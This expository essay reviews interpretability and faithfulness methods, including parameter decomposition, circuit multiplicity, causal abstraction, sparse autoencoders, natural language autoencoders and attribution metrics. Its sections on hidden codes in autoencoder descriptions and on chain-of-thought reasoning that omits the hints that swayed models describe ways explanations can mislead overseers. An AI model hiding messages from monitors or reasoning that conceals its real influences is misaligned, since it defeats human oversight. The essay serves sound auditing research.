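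To enforce this, the training procedure multiplies each part by a number *m*<sub>c</sub> between the part's importance, *g*<sub>c</sub>, and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalizes any resulting change in the model's output, both when the strengths are random and when a second optimizer picks them to change the output as much as possible. Other terms in the objective keep the number of important parts low, discourage parts that do several jobs, and keep the remainder small.

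The output has to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one part adds 3 points to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could pass as unimportant if they were only ever removed together. Removing just one shifts the score by 3, so both are important under the stricter rule.

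The strict rule also excludes a decomposition that would otherwise look perfect. For each text in the training data, one could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text, and give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A final part with importance 0 would make the parts sum to the original weights. Running only the important part would always give the right output, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. It fails the strict rule because switching the parts invented for other texts back on spoils the output.

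The remainder, Δ, has zero importance by definition. This makes the method easier to refute, unlike the residual in Steerling-8B, which made the parts add up correctly whatever the concepts were. The adversary can remove Δ, and training penalizes the decomposition if the output then changes. With Δ removed and all the other parts at full strength, the model's error in predicting text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The gap is larger than it looks, because the original had reached 2.72 after about 82 per cent of its training compute.

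Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" and ran several checks beyond their training objective. One check measured the error when only the parts with nonzero importance remained. They left it out of training because a decomposition can easily "cheat" on it. The error was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. The important parts therefore capture much of the model's behaviour, but far from all of it.

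Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the decomposition with removals newly chosen by an adversary to do damage. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts completely change the output. They argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to be perfectly robust, because an unlimited adversary could add up tiny, random effects from many parts that the model isn't really using. The argument is reasonable, but they admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough, which makes it hard to say which results would count as failure.

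Other checks are more encouraging. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half as many available as in the main run or four times as many, whereas rival methods used more when more were available. Removing two parts that appeared to predict a closing angle bracket lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046. Rewriting one part by hand made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. However, the researchers chose a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better with fewer side effects.

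Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gave only partly similar results. The best-matching parts had an average similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts and 1 for identical ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

Even with one decomposition, the size of an explanation depends heavily on the criterion used to select it. When a search for the parts that predict a closing bracket only had to reproduce the output with all other parts removed, it kept 14 parts. When an adversary could restore any of the other parts at any strength, the search kept 158. The 14-part explanation predicted the bracket correctly with the other parts removed but failed completely against the adversary.

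### Many circuits for one behaviour

The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". An explanation of how the network computes XOR should distinguish between these two methods.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives roughly 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from just two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

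As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits first rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. These are toy networks, and language models might be different. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

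The XOR network performs one computation with all its weights, rather than running 85 programs at once. Each of the 85 circuits is a part that could reproduce the output if the rest of the network were missing. Knowing this does not show whether the full network relies on that circuit, just as knowing that a hospital can run on either mains electricity or a generator does not show which is in use.

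Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. Ordinary training also does not guarantee that a network uses the smallest circuit that would work.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour. It is riskier for an auditor, because two explanations of a language model can make the same predictions for every prompt tried so far but differ on a new one.

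### Finding an algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires the network's intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, to match the algorithm's. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the carry value from the second sum replaces the one in the first, the algorithm outputs 81. The experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether it also outputs 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output.

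To make the swap, the experimenter must know where the network represents the carry, which may be spread across many neurons. An alignment map is a reversible function that re-expresses the activation so that the carry has its own coordinates. The experimenter usually trains the map to make the swaps succeed, and so again uses the same criterion to select and to score.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the map can be any reversible function. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs lead to different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. The activation then identifies the input, so the map can compute the carry from it and select a new activation that leads to the required answer. The experimenter therefore attributes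 to the network a computation that the map performs. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights scored 100 per cent for matching an algorithm that completes a sentence with the right name, although the models could not do this task themselves.

The standard reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions, which are not powerful enough for this construction. The restriction makes sense if networks store information linearly, but growing evidence suggests that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so one could compare the map a trained network needs with the one an untrained network needs. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable for greater accuracy.

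*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps can mislead too. An ordinary English model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The thought experiment adds one neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose this neuron has a value of −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and that the model's internal value for grammatical number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about one man has the values (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (2, −1). A map could treat the sum of the two values as a single feature, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To replace the man's sum with the woman's, the intervention adds 2 to each value, giving (0, 1). The gender neuron still has no effect on the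 output, but grammatical number has changed from −1 to 1, so the model now outputs "are". The experimenter could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though the intervention created that connection.

They call the result a parasite feature and prove that the trick is general. If one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough by some property, and another direction controls the output, a linear map can join the two even if the model never does. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also join them. They trained maps only slightly more flexible than rotations on a real language model, and these maps could make the subject's gender control the verb.

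It is more plausible that a model uses a carry in addition than that it chooses verbs by gender, and the MIB benchmark includes the carry hypothesis. The same kind of map found an apparent carry feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed the feature's two directions, accuracy was still 98.8 per cent. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that the model had never used them. The researchers found further evidence that the feature was not genuine when they moved activations within the plane of the two directions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the one that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, the corresponding directions could be lined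 up.

In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention of this kind can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention is not necessarily unfaithful, and that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control what the model does. The carry feature does give an experimenter some control, since it can change the output from 91 to 81. But if the experimenter deleted the feature to stop the model from carrying, the model could still add.

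## Descriptions judged by how well they rebuild an activation

Researchers who look for circuits keep the parts of a network that reproduce its output. Others describe an activation, and prefer descriptions with enough information to rebuild it. This criterion needs no labels or human judge, because a computer can compare the rebuilt vector with the original. However, a false description can also meet the criterion.

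### Sparse autoencoders and random directions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. Its encoder sets the strength *z*<sub>j</sub> of each direction *d*<sub>j</sub>, and its decoder adds them up, along with a constant, to get the rebuilt activation *x̂*. Training minimizes the average of

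$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. Researchers hope the directions are features that the network uses. After training, they label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the training requires the directions to be readable.

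A small reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the network used. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and the network built it from 3 units of (1, 0) and 2 units of (0, 1). An autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from 2 units of (1, 1) and 1 unit of (1, 0). Both versions use two directions, so the number of active directions can't distinguish them either.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the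 variance in the activations, although three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent.

Real language models come with no list of correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three partly random versions. One had random directions that training could not change, another had a random encoder, and the third had directions that started out random and could move by at most about 37 degrees. The random versions scored surprisingly close to the ordinary ones. Explained variance was 0.79 for the third version, compared with 0.85 for full training. On a test of whether a written label predicts which texts activate a direction, the random baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. For finding a single direction that tracks a concept such as sentiment, the random baselines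 scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. For editing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

The version that comes closest is only partly random, however. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 (1 is perfect alignment) with any feature that is useful in training. The strictly frozen versions did worse on some measures, explaining only about 60 per cent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 for editing facts. Yet random directions sometimes tracked concepts as well as trained ones, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 entries will contain some that correlate with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A new design that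 clearly beat the random versions would have better evidence in its favour.

### From an activation to English and back

The code in an autoencoder can also be ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic and called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model they are meant to explain.

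The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation and include a placeholder in the prompt. Language models convert each word of a prompt into a vector before processing it, and the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about the activation.

The second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description but not the original text, and a simple learned formula converts its internal state at the last word into an estimate of the original activation.

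An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last word, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it predicts the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases", since Claude sees only the text and has to guess what the activation encodes.

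Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. Together the two models minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbalizer's description, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. A further penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift away from those it learned in the warm start. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the same measure of difference between probabilities that researchers use to score circuits.

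Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

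The objective rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not require the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to the content of the activation. The descriptions are fluent English because of the warm start and the style penalty. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

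Still, the descriptions have led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The faulty data confirmed the suspicion independently of the NLA.

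### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Many claims in these descriptions are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude model split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. Claims about the general theme were right most often, followed by claims about names and then claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real set of Korean annals that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLAs for recurring themes and distrusting individual details.

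*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for the open model Qwen. The input text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. In one description, the verbalizer offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" as real names. All three are wrong, but a reader can tell that the input text is about somebody's real name, and two of the invented surnames look a little like Grizzell.

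Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect it to fall if false claims make activations harder to rebuild. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved, ending between 78 and 84 per cent. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the share was between 76 and 93 per cent.

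These figures probably overstate how much of the descriptions is false. The verbalizer often predicts what will come next, and the judge saw only the text up to that point, so a correct prediction could count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained enough accurate information for another language model, given only a description from one of the released NLAs, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can therefore be highly informative as a whole even if most of its sentences are unreliable.

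Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to find out which ones the reconstructor was using. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern held on average but was noisy in individual descriptions, so the change in error is only weak evidence about whether a particular claim is true.

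Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a harsher test on the released NLA for a Qwen model, replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative rather than deleting it. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test misses a lot, since a related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the test missed real dependence at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 7 per cent, which is still low. Simple classifiers also recovered the activation's general subject much more easily than specific facts. The verbalizer may therefore be filling in details the activation never contained.

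### Testing for hidden codes

The two models train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, "formal tone" might come to mean French text, and the reconstructor would do well while human readers were misled. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but it also removed information. In a similar test, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an uninvolved model rewrite descriptions from a released NLA. This worsened the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as substituting the description of a different activation would have.

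These results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, including any falsehood in it. If the reconstructor used "the dog is brown" as a signal that a story was set at night, it might use "the dog has brown fur" the same way.

Codes of this second kind appeared when Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes made from templates, where every fact was known. In all five ordinary runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. Switching to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer exposed the codes. Changing the coded claims affected the original reconstructor 53 to 89 per cent of the time, but the new one only 8 to 23 per cent of the time. True claims kept their effect on the new reconstructor. Natural text is much more varied than Dingeto's templates, and nobody has shown that the released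 NLAs use such codes, but a paraphrase test is not enough to rule them out.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the warm start supplies the style of the descriptions, it might supply their content too. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in July 2026 by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start and keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents. Their control NLA, which had a normal warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with the 0.75 Anthropic had obtained with 100,000 documents.

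In the first experiment, Zhang and Turner added a line from the Roman senator Cato to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose it because Qwen is unlikely to hold that opinion. If the verbalizer kept repeating the sentence, Claude could make a model appear to hold an ideology it did not have. After the warm start, the verbalizer did add the sentence to everything it wrote, but the sentence vanished completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. This probably happened because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to rebuild any of them.

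In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions so that the sentiment would be harder to remove. One description compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9 per cent of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it. Neither was admiring, and one was about Carthage College.

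These results are reassuring about material unrelated to the activation. In the third experiment, Zhang and Turner used claims that were false but related to the text. They told Claude to write only false statements, and it mostly did. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. But it nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly.

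They then had another Claude model check the finished NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts and give partial credit to claims that were partly right. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knew whether it was true of the model's computation.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
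| Claims true of the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, as measured by FVE, but its claims were true less than a tenth as often. Over reinforcement learning, its claims became true very slightly more often, while the normal NLA's became true considerably less often.

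Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words provide most of the information used in the reconstruction. Earlier research had found that removing the last passage of a description, which describes the end of the text, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the others made little difference. In a quick side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only that last passage reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages when it reads about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the crafts from the villages. The false claims would then encode the true content, and a paraphrase would preserve that code.

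One old, small model and a reduced set of documents are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. But the small training set is probably not why the normal NLA was so inaccurate. Lek and colleagues tested the NLA that Anthropic released for the same Qwen model and found that the text did not support 92.6 per cent of its claims. The remaining 7 per cent or so is close to Zhang and Turner's figure. The size of the model may matter more. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 got 64 per cent of themes right, 28 per cent of names and similar items, and 24 per cent of details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the table. Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but a user who chose among these NLAs by FVE alone would have picked a less truthful one.

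### Identifying a state and saying what it does

The false claims in these experiments were about the text, so a reader who has the text can catch them. An auditor is more interested in what an activation does inside the model, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test this.

They give the example of a description that says a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part characterizes the state by saying what it does, and deleting it might not change the reconstruction. Someone could also replace it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector, so a false account that moved it very little would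 score about as well as the true one.

Two true descriptions can also differ in how much they explain. For the model that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but the first also shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only what the two phrases have in common, they would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that a real activation contains more than Texas and that the phrases would not score identically in practice. The comparison shows only that nothing in the criterion favors the more explanatory phrase.

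The deletion experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. If true claims help rebuild the activation more than false ones, the reconstruction error carries some information about truth. They reply that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right content. This would explain why a related false claim helps more than an unrelated one, and why true claims, which are usually the closest, help most. They add that if the objective favoured truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, but they did not.

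I think this reply only partly succeeds. Closeness can be good evidence of truth without being the same thing, just as the height of a mercury column is good evidence of temperature. More importantly, every claim in the deletion experiment was about the input text, so the experiment does not show whether true accounts of the model's processing have the same advantage.

The line between the two kinds of claim is also less sharp than the example suggests. "The model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" helps identify an activation that encodes the word "rabbit", and it also describes what the activation is for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed such a description to mention a mouse. When they applied the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model, its rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction, but say that the words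 are credited only for that change. Only the change in the model's behaviour showed that the state affected the rhyme.

Sood tests this more directly in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*. Sood asked two open models questions with and without pressure towards one answer, such as a user's stated opinion, and recorded whether the pressure changed the answer. Sood then added a sentence to 200 NLA descriptions per model, saying either that the opinion had swayed the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length did.

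The activations contained at least some of the missing information. When the pressure was a claim that most people had chosen a certain answer, a simple classifier trained on the activations scored 0.859 at telling changed answers from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the words of the descriptions scored 0.577. The gap was under 0.1 for the other kinds of pressure that Sood compared. One of these was the stated opinions used in the added-sentence test, where the descriptions already predicted the outcome fairly well. Adding a true sentence may therefore have given little new information, but that does not explain why adding a false one did no extra harm. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether the pressure had worked. The added-sentence result covers one kind of claim, in wording unlike what a verbalizer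 normally writes, but it is what Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts.

Denamganaï found a similar gap for claims about the text. When the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the reconstructor favoured the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it favoured the original only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The figure is also rough because the test assumed that the verbalizer's own description was true, which it often isn't. Denamganaï attributes the problem to the objective, which compares each description with a single activation and never requires the description to rule out a competing account.

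In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same method. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but Chalnev judged that they were "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation".

### Changing the reward or the model

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the description gives only that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description earns no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur, which is easier when the direction is known to be horizontal.

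With this reward, 61 to 73 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84 per cent with standard training on the same models, and the descriptions remained about as informative. The improvement is worthwhile, but most claims still lacked support. The reward is still for identifying the activation, and Lek and colleagues say that a richer reward guarantees neither support from the text nor faithfulness to the mechanism.

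Dingeto instead changes the model that needs explaining. During its training, small classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, which encourages the model to keep those facts easy to read. A separate classifier can then check a verbalizer's claims about them. On a small language model, this check ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Dingeto also had an adversary rewrite false descriptions to improve their reconstruction score, which removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for being false. The separate classifier still scored 0.95, because it read the activation and the adversary could change only the text. Someone has to choose the facts before training, so the method would not help with a goal that nobody had thought to look for.

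## Whether measures of faithfulness agree with one another

The language autoencoder that started from false descriptions scored well on reconstruction but badly on truth. Two measures that conflict like this can't both be good measures of one property. Agreement would have been some evidence for both, but the strength of that evidence would depend on what the measures have in common.

There are many measures of faithfulness to compare. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading conferences. They found that 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

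### Three formulas and a short review

Many measures compare the model's output on the original input with its output on an altered one. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) introduced two of them for explanations that highlight words. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class for the text *x*, let *r* be the highlighted words, and let *x*∖*r* be the text without them. Then

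$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

A faithful highlight should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should make it less confident. It should score low on sufficiency, because those words alone should keep the model confident. *ERASER* offers both measures as simple first proposals and leaves open how best to measure faithfulness.

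For explanations that give every input a number, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here φ is the list of numbers, *f* is the model's output, and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. The first term is the fall in output the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. A score of 0 is perfect.

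Suppose a film review reads "Dull, not funny", and a classifier gives these probabilities that it is negative:

| Words the classifier receives | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| dull, not, funny | 0.95 |
| not, funny | 0.90 |
| dull, funny | 0.50 |
| dull, not | 0.85 |
| dull | 0.80 |
| not | 0.60 |
| funny | 0.10 |

One explanation highlights "dull", with a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Another highlights "not", with a sufficiency of 0.35 and a comprehensiveness of 0.45. "Dull" is therefore more faithful by sufficiency, where lower is better, and "not" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both calculations are correct, because "dull" is nearly enough by itself for a negative prediction, whereas "not" is weak by itself but stops "funny" from counting as praise.

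Even a single measure, infidelity, can score the same explanation differently depending on the choice of *I*. Suppose each word is coded as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and *I* deletes one word at random. An explanation that gives 0.05 to "dull", 0.45 to "not" and 0.10 to "funny" predicts the effect of each deletion exactly, so its infidelity is 0. If *I* instead deletes two words at random, the same explanation predicts that the output will fall by 0.55 when only "dull" is left, but it falls by 0.15. Over the three possible deletions, infidelity is about 0.11.

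Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular methods are each optimal for some choice of *I*, the distribution of changes made to the input. For tiny changes to one input, the best explanation is the model's local slope. For a certain way of deleting random groups of inputs, the best explanation is the Shapley values. A developer who is free to choose *I* can therefore pick one under which their preferred method scores best.

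Shanklin and colleagues found that the three measures conflict even in a model where adding an input never lowers the output. For each pair of measures, they found two explanations of the same output that the two measures rank in opposite orders. The conflict between highlights therefore does not depend on an odd word like "funny", which lowers the output when added to "dull".

### What the measures leave open

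To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues split a measure into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. They write this as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega; s)],$$

where *e* is the explanation, *x* the input and *s* the model's score. The comparisons ω come from the distribution ν, ℓ assesses each one, and 𝒜 combines the assessments. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, between the text with and without the highlight, and the assessment is the fall in the score. Infidelity makes many comparisons, assesses each by its squared error, and averages them. A measure called faithfulness correlation resets random groups of inputs to baseline values. It then correlates the fall in the score with the total importance that the explanation gave to each group.

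Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They then considered three possible reasons why the measures disagree. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is. For example, one person might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires only that removing the named inputs lowers the score. People might instead share one idea that is too vague to measure until someone fills in the details, and fill them in differently. Or they might agree on the details but estimate the same quantity with different errors.

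Shanklin and colleagues favour the second account and call faithfulness "incompletely specified". The rewriting is exact, so the measures define different quantities, which counts against error alone as the explanation for their disagreement. All eight check a claim against the model's outputs, so they appear to share one standard of accuracy. But a general demand for accuracy doesn't settle whether a highlight means "these words were enough" or "these words were needed".

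The last point is convincing, and the film review illustrates it. The argument against rival ideas is weaker. The framework admits only measures that depend on the model's outputs, so they all share that standard. Someone who wants an explanation to accurately describe the steps between input and output disagrees more fundamentally with all eight.

### How a bank's rule chooses reasons

If the details of a measure are open, the way an explanation is used might settle them. Shanklin and colleagues tried this with Wells Fargo's rule for credit-denial notices, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values. The bank has filed a patent application for the rule. They proved that no notice of the same length can score higher on a variant of faithfulness correlation than the one the rule picks. Whether notices should be judged by that measure is still an open question.

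The setting helps in choosing the reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender rejected an application instead of approving it, and one of its legal purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. Both are reasons to compare the applicant with somebody who only just qualified. The regulation's official interpretation gives a similar example, in which the lender compares the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every factor.

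Factors that act together are harder to rank. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 points and recent loan applications add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley formula splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either unlisted factor would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, an applicant relying on the notice would have no reason to check it.

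Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case but fail if the 4 points apply when *either* factor is bad. When both are bad, changing only one makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. The regulation requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this, leaving the bank to justify its division.

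### Whether the model mentioned the hint

Somebody also has to interpret a written explanation, such as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues tested such reasoning in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features swayed models even when the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

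In 2025, Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a rate by asking models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a different answer. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint seems to have caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Across six kinds of hint, it was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

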